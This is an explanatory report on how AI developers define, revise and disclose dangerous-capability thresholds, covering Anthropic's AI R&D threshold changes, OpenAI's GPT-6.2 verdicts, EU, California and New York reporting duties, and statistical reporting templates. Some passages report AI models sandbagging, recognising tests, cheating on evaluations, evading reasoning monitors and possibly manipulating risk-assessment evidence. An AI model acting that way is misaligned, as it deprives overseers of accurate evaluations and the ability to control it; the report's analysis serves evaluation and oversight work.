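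Another weakness of the acceleration part is that a doubling takes time to detect. Suppose a capability index normally rises 10 points a year and each reading has a standard error of 2 points. The gain between two readings then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so at a doubled rate it would take about seven months for the gain to exceed the normal gain by two standard errors. By then, the developer would have made about 14 months of normal progress. Counting a doubling that Anthropic expects, as well as one it observes, reduces this delay and helps explain why Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models.

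### Three changes that look alike

Headlines may describe a developer's models as "still below the threshold" even though the developer has changed the threshold, how it measures the models, or what it believes about them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report involved all three changes. The company was applying a definition of the threshold that was about five weeks old. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. It had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were saturated, according to a news report carried by Webull.

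In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI speeding up research would not meet the threshold if overall progress did not accelerate. Progress from other sources might slow, for example because computing power grows more slowly, while help from AI makes up the difference. Anthropic reasoned that these two effects might continue to offset each other.

Three invented cases show how much the wording matters. In each, the fastest past rate without AI help was 10 points a year.

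| Case | Replaces an entry-level researcher? | Twice as fast as without AI? | July acceleration test met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model does all entry-level work. Progress is 12 points a year and would be 9 without AI | Yes | No | No |
| People still direct the work. Progress is 10 points a year and would be 4 without AI | No | Yes | No |
| People still direct the work. Progress is 22 points a year and would be 10 without AI | No | Yes | Yes |

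The first row shows why later claims can't be compared directly with the one about Opus 4.6. Replacing the whole research staff is harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, so a model that can't do it may well be able to replace an entry-level researcher. The verdict on Opus 5 therefore doesn't settle the older question of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

A new definition can also hide a change in belief. Suppose an evaluator estimates that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithm. The probability that the true factor is at least 2 is 23 percent. When the tests saturate, the evaluator widens the standard deviation to 0.5, which raises the probability to 33 percent. Under the July wording, progress must also be at least twice the fastest past rate. If the evaluator estimates that ratio at 1.2, with a standard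 deviation of 0.25 on the logarithm, the probability of meeting the threshold is at most 2 percent. The evaluator has become more worried, but the definition has become harder to meet, so anyone who saw only the first and last figures would think that the danger had fallen from 23 to 2 percent.

Changing the measure can have just as large an effect. Anthropic combined many benchmark scores into one index and estimated how much faster progress had become by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. The rate had risen 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, so the same scores can put the increase below a doubling or far above it. Neither figure is enough to show whether a model meets the July wording, because an increase might have causes other than automated research. The policy also sets a minimum of three model generations for the past rate but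 no minimum period for the doubled one, so a short burst can look like a lasting change.

The simplest protection is to publish the verdict on a result under both the old and the new rule. Anthropic published enough information for readers to apply both rules to a biological test of Opus 4.6, in which experts used the model to write protocols for making a virus. Anthropic had originally treated fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign, but lowered that figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. The protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, so they did not meet the warning threshold under either rule.

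### Better definition or moved goalposts

A developer has good reason to change a threshold that turns out to be a poor proxy for the danger it represents. If harmless progress can trigger the threshold, the developer may apply safeguards that aren't needed. Anthropic says it wants this threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up the building of still better ones, and that this has proved difficult to define. Given that purpose, its reasoning about offsetting effects is sound, because there is less reason to fear runaway progress if progress isn't accelerating.

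The purpose may be too narrow, however. Anthropic warns in its policy that at this threshold, models might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That problem depends on how much of the work models do, not on whether overall progress has doubled. In the second case in the table, AI accounts for more than half the pace of progress, but the July test isn't met. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings covers part of this gap.

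Critics can also point to the timing. In February, Anthropic said it was highly likely that models would soon cross AI R&D-4, and later that month it replaced that threshold with a higher one. In May, it made the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, harder to reach. A company that profits from releasing models has an incentive to notice flaws that make a threshold too easy to reach and to overlook those that make it too hard. Even if each revision has a good reason, a series of changes in the same direction is some evidence of this bias, because unbiased corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to reach.

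The charge is weaker against the July revision, which probably did not decide the August verdict. Anthropic believed that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it would have fallen short of the threshold even if it had compared progress only with a world without AI. The February revision is harder to defend on this ground, because the policy no longer requires a verdict on whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so it kept the main precaution attached to the old threshold.

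The threshold also concerns what happens inside the company, so the most important models may be unreleased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. A developer can use such a model to speed up its own research without releasing it. A claim about research automation therefore needs to cover internal models, and Anthropic requires its risk reports to include those that pose significantly greater risks in this area.

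### OpenAI's split verdict on GPT-6.2

In a November 2026 system card, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach that level, so by the company's assessment GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had not reached it. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier.

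OpenAI's High level is a lower bar than Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines High as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Its Critical level, which involves fully automated AI research or a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, is closer to Anthropic's threshold. A model that doubled each researcher's output might meet High and, by the calculation above, speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. Placing GPT-6.2 Astra at High is therefore consistent with placing a similarly capable Claude model below Anthropic's threshold.

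The verdicts put Astra above Sol but don't show how far apart the two models are. Two identical models exactly at the threshold would receive different verdicts half the time if each verdict were a coin toss. An evaluator should treat Sol as a borderline case unless the scores show a clear gap, and should retest it if someone finds a scaffold that greatly improves Astra.

Sandbagging, which lowers a model's scores, would also affect the two verdicts differently. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If GPT-6.2 Astra held back, it might be further above the High threshold than it appeared, but that gives no reason to doubt that it reached High. If Sol held back, the finding that it fell short would be less secure.

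The verdict about Sol matters less than the labels suggest, because OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models, which were also at Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had described some of the relevant controls before the designation, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra: stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment test that could block internal use. It introduced these mainly because of cyber risks, but they also apply when a model works on its successors. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting that Astra had reached High, but did not expect the safeguards to be enough in the situations where they would matter most. He pointed to another finding in the same system card, that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

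## Rules for reporting a result and correcting an earlier claim

A developer's claim that its model is below a danger threshold stays in the system card until the developer changes it, even if someone later finds a scaffold that takes the model over the threshold. Whether the developer must change it depends on which rules apply and on what it promised in its own framework.

### Europe's duty to update

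Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Following the Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

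The Code (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a developer to write a Model Report before putting a model on the European market. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. One such condition could be four or more successes in ten attempts at a particular hacking task.

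The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer stands up. The Code's examples include:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the old tests, or test methods have improved materially.

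New information about a test can therefore trigger an update even if the model hasn't changed. It is less clear whether a borderline result does, because the Code requires the justification to be "materially undermined". If the developer wrote down a maximum acceptable probability of danger, anyone who has the new result can check whether the probability now exceeds that maximum. Otherwise, the developer is the first to judge whether its own justification still holds.

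The Code requires the developer to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, without specifying a number of days. If the developer is deliberately changing a model, it must finish the update before the change reaches the market. The developer must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, access to the update within five business days of its internal approval. A developer that spends three months on its internal review can still meet the five-day deadline, though the AI Office might dispute that three months was reasonable.

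Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but the Code exempts models whose capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. Only the general duty to update therefore covers a new result on an unchanged model.

The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions, along with a changelog that gives the date of each update and the reasons for it. Developers publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The regulator may therefore know that a claim has changed before the public does.

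### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't expressly require a developer to revise a report when new evidence makes it outdated. A test score also isn't among the incidents the law requires developers to report, most of which involve actual harm.

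Other parts of the law partly make up for this. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also follow their own published frameworks, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer could therefore break this second requirement by ignoring a borderline result, but only if its framework promised to reassess a model when new evidence appears.

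SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company honestly claims in March that its model is below a threshold and a test in June contradicts this, the March statement probably remains lawful. If the company repeats the claim in July, that is a new statement, and whether it is reasonable depends on what the company knew in July. The law doesn't specify whether leaving the March statement online counts as repeating it.

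According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added the good-faith exception while narrowing the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception makes corrections less risky, because a company that admits an honest mistake is not admitting to a violation. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban still gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. At release, large developers must summarise their assessments, which limits how much they can avoid the subject. After release, when a correction would be due, silence is usually the safest course for the company.

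New York has a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the current version, which replaced an earlier one, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, the transparency report is due at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, as paraphrased by the tracking service PolicyRisk.

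The two states differ more on incident reporting. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped a proposal for third-party audits. Summaries disagree about the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while BillTrack50 gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

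### What a useful report contains

None of these laws specifies the statistics that a reader needs to weigh a test, but voluntary standards go further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmark tests. It is meant to help developers present their results clearly and outsiders judge whether a report gives enough detail to assess the test. It includes model examples and a three-page template. The first version covers only benchmarks, not cyber ranges or laboratory trials with novices.

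Kaur proposes a longer template for red-team tests that found no harm, which asks for the quantities that determine how far a result should change someone's mind. With a small change it also works for tests that found something. If q₁ is the success rate expected from a dangerous model and q₀ the rate expected from a safe one, k successes in n independent attempts give a likelihood ratio of

(q₁ / q₀)ᵏ × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

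The table fills in the main fields for the running example.

| Field | Four successes in ten |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One attempt at the hacking task |
| Exact counts | 4 successes, 10 attempts |
| Dependence between trials | Assumed to be zero. A correlation of 0.1 would make the ten attempts worth about five |
| Rate for dangerous models | 50%, which the evaluator should measure on a positive control |
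| Rate for safe models | 20%, measured or at least bounded |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.3 |

The trial unit, here either a prompt or a response, is easy to overlook. Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2 stated that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so it had scored 1,640 responses. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the rate per response was between 0.2 and 1.2 percent. The report omitted the rate per response, which is the one that matters for deployment because users receive individual responses.

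In what Kaur calls a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from 2023 to 2025, only one result gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the disclosures reported how far the trials depended on one another. Developers already have most of the numbers needed for the template, but the success rate for safe models is hard to estimate because doing so requires a model that the evaluator has other reasons to consider safe.

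### Results that did not support the conclusion

A report can include complete numbers and still not explain how they support its verdict. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected that developers often published strong scores and then declared their models safe without giving the reasoning that connected the two.

OpenAI's report on o3 included four biological tests. OpenAI described the first as nearing saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts on the other three. The company still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of High. It did not explain how it reached this judgment or what result would have changed it.

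In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden text. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70 percent of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been enough. A reader can't interpret such a result without knowing how dangerous models usually score. It suggests the model is dangerous if they typically score about 70 percent, but safe if they nearly always score above 95 percent.

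Stein-Perlman also gives examples of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, so Meta's claim was true even though its argument was wrong.

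The same may be true of o3, since OpenAI later lowered one of the model's laboratory scores and Active Site's trial found no clear benefit to novices. But OpenAI had neither piece of evidence when it published the claim, so neither is a defense against the criticism of its report.

Later reports changed in some respects. Stein-Perlman's page links to an August 2025 follow-up titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which is consistent with that summer's precautionary designations. Once a developer treats a model as High, it has to show that the safeguards work and no longer has to argue that the model is weak.

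Anthropic also became more open about saturated tests. It wrote in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report that one biology test could no longer rule out danger, but according to Stein-Perlman, it did not mention this in its Claude 4 report. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged the same problem with its tests of AI research.

A broader comparison needs the same checklist for every report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed et al., 2025) uses the STREAM standard to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they are a baseline. Repeating the comparison with system cards from 2026 would test whether reporting has improved across the industry or only in examples like Anthropic's.

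### Why the likelihood ratio and the prior belong apart

Suppose an evaluator publishes only the conclusion that a model has a 21 percent probability of being dangerous. If a reader had put the probability at 30 percent before the test, how they should revise that estimate depends on how the evaluator arrived at 21 percent.

| Evaluator's prior | Likelihood ratio | Evaluator's posterior | Reader's posterior, from a 30% prior |
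|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 21% | 92% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 21% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.26 | 21% | 10% |

The same published figure could justify near-certainty of danger or considerable reassurance, depending on the prior. If the evaluator also publishes the likelihood ratio, readers can multiply their own prior odds by it to get their updated odds. The evaluator should also list the evidence behind its prior, because readers who rely on the same earlier tests might otherwise count them twice.

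The likelihood ratio depends on assumed success rates for safe and dangerous models, so a report should give the raw counts beside it. For example, if safe models succeed in 20 percent of attempts, four successes in ten give a ratio of 2.8 if dangerous models succeed in 40 percent of attempts, 1.3 if they succeed in 60 percent, and 0.4 if they succeed in 70 percent. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's assumed rate for dangerous models can recalculate the ratio from the counts.

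Even whether a model "passed" depends on the reader's prior probability that it is dangerous. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a reader who starts at 10 percent can do without safeguards when the model succeeds at most once in ten attempts. A reader who starts at 50 percent can do without them only when the model fails all ten.

### Registering the test in advance

Kaur also wants evaluators to register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision rules before anyone decides on deployment. In the running example, a developer that sees a score of four and then moves the alarm from four to five raises the share of dangerous models that the test misses from 17 to 38 percent. Outsiders can't detect the change unless the original alarm level is on record. The conditions that the European Code requires in a Model Report are a form of registration, although the AI Office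 may be the only outside body that sees them.

Evaluators can't foresee everything, though. METR could not have listed every way GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat, and AISI did not plan for a misconfigured router. An evaluator that rigidly follows a registered plan would have to report a score from a test it knows is broken. New models also arrive every few months, so a plan may be out of date before anyone uses it.

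The evaluator can change the registered plan as long as it discloses the changes. It would record the date and reason for each one, then publish the result under both the old and new rules, much as METR published three scoring treatments. A change deserves more trust if the evaluator made it before seeing the results. An outside reviewer should check any later change that makes the model look safer, because the developer has most to gain from such changes. The register also has to list every planned test, or a developer could register five and mention only the most favourable.

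### Security and commercial secrets

An attacker could learn from a detailed public plan for a biological test which skills experts regard as the main obstacles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) weighs openness against information hazards, where the content itself is dangerous, and attention hazards, where the danger comes from publicity. It proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would receive high-level findings, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Trusted organisations would also see full threat models and detailed methods. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would remain confidential.

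The Frontier Model Forum notes that the right level for several of these items may depend on the results. This makes sense for security, since an alarming result may be more dangerous to publish than a reassuring one. But if developers publish mainly reassuring results, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Developers could avoid this by committing to publish at least the test's date, the model version and the resulting likelihood ratio, whatever the outcome, since a number like 2.3 does not help anyone make a weapon.

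A developer can also register a plan without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan. The developer later shows the plan to a regulator, who recomputes the code. If the plan had been changed, the code would be different.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold results, because disclosure mainly harms the company, while a false claim of safety can harm everyone else. But the elicitation methods that produce high scores can be valuable to competitors. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

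Independent evaluators can reduce the need to trust a developer about what it has left out. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and has published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. An evaluator is a stronger check if it can publish without the developer's permission.

### A worked correction

In this invented example, a developer published the claim "The model is below the threshold" in March 2027, and the model then succeeded in four of ten attempts at the hacking task.

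> Correction, 9 June 2027. On 2 March the developer stated: "The model is below the threshold." The statement now reads: "Version 1.2 is probably below the threshold, but there is a 21 percent chance that it is not." The developer's estimate in March was 10 percent. From 1 to 4 June the developer gave version 1.2 ten attempts at a hacking task, with its safeguards switched off, and it succeeded in four. The developer made no other attempts at this task, and did not repeat the March tests, fine-tune the model or test version 1.3. If a model at the threshold succeeds in half of its attempts and a model below it in a fifth, the attempts are independent and the scoring is correct, as the developer assumes, the likelihood ratio is 2.3. The earlier 10 percent already includes the March tests, and was too low if those tests could not have detected the capability. Starting from even odds, the new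 result would give 70 percent. The developer considers a missed danger five times as bad as a false alarm, so it adds safeguards when the probability is above 1 in 6, and it added them today. By 30 June it will make 30 more attempts under the same rules and publish the result. Nine or fewer successes would lower the probability to 5 percent or less, and the developer would remove the safeguards. Ten would leave it just above 1 in 6, and eleven or more would raise it to at least 45 percent. A fault in the scoring program would require a new correction.

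The follow-up has 30 attempts because too many dangerous models would pass with only ten. In 30 attempts, a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of scoring nine or fewer, while a safe model has about a 94 percent chance.

The notice is credible only if the developer wrote down the 10 percent in March. If it chose the number in June, it could claim to have started at 1 percent and report that the probability had risen only to 2.3 percent.

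Readers may also reject the assumption that a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm. Because the notice gives this ratio separately from the probability, someone who thinks the ratio should be 100 can accept the evidence and still object that the safeguards came too late.

The old sentence should stay visible on the original page, with the date and reason for the change. EvalEval, a public database of AI test results, already does something similar. It lets anyone report a wrong number and keeps a version history of its corrections. The developer should also check which other claims relied on the March statement. If it placed version 1.3 below the threshold because that version resembled version 1.2, it has to correct that claim too.
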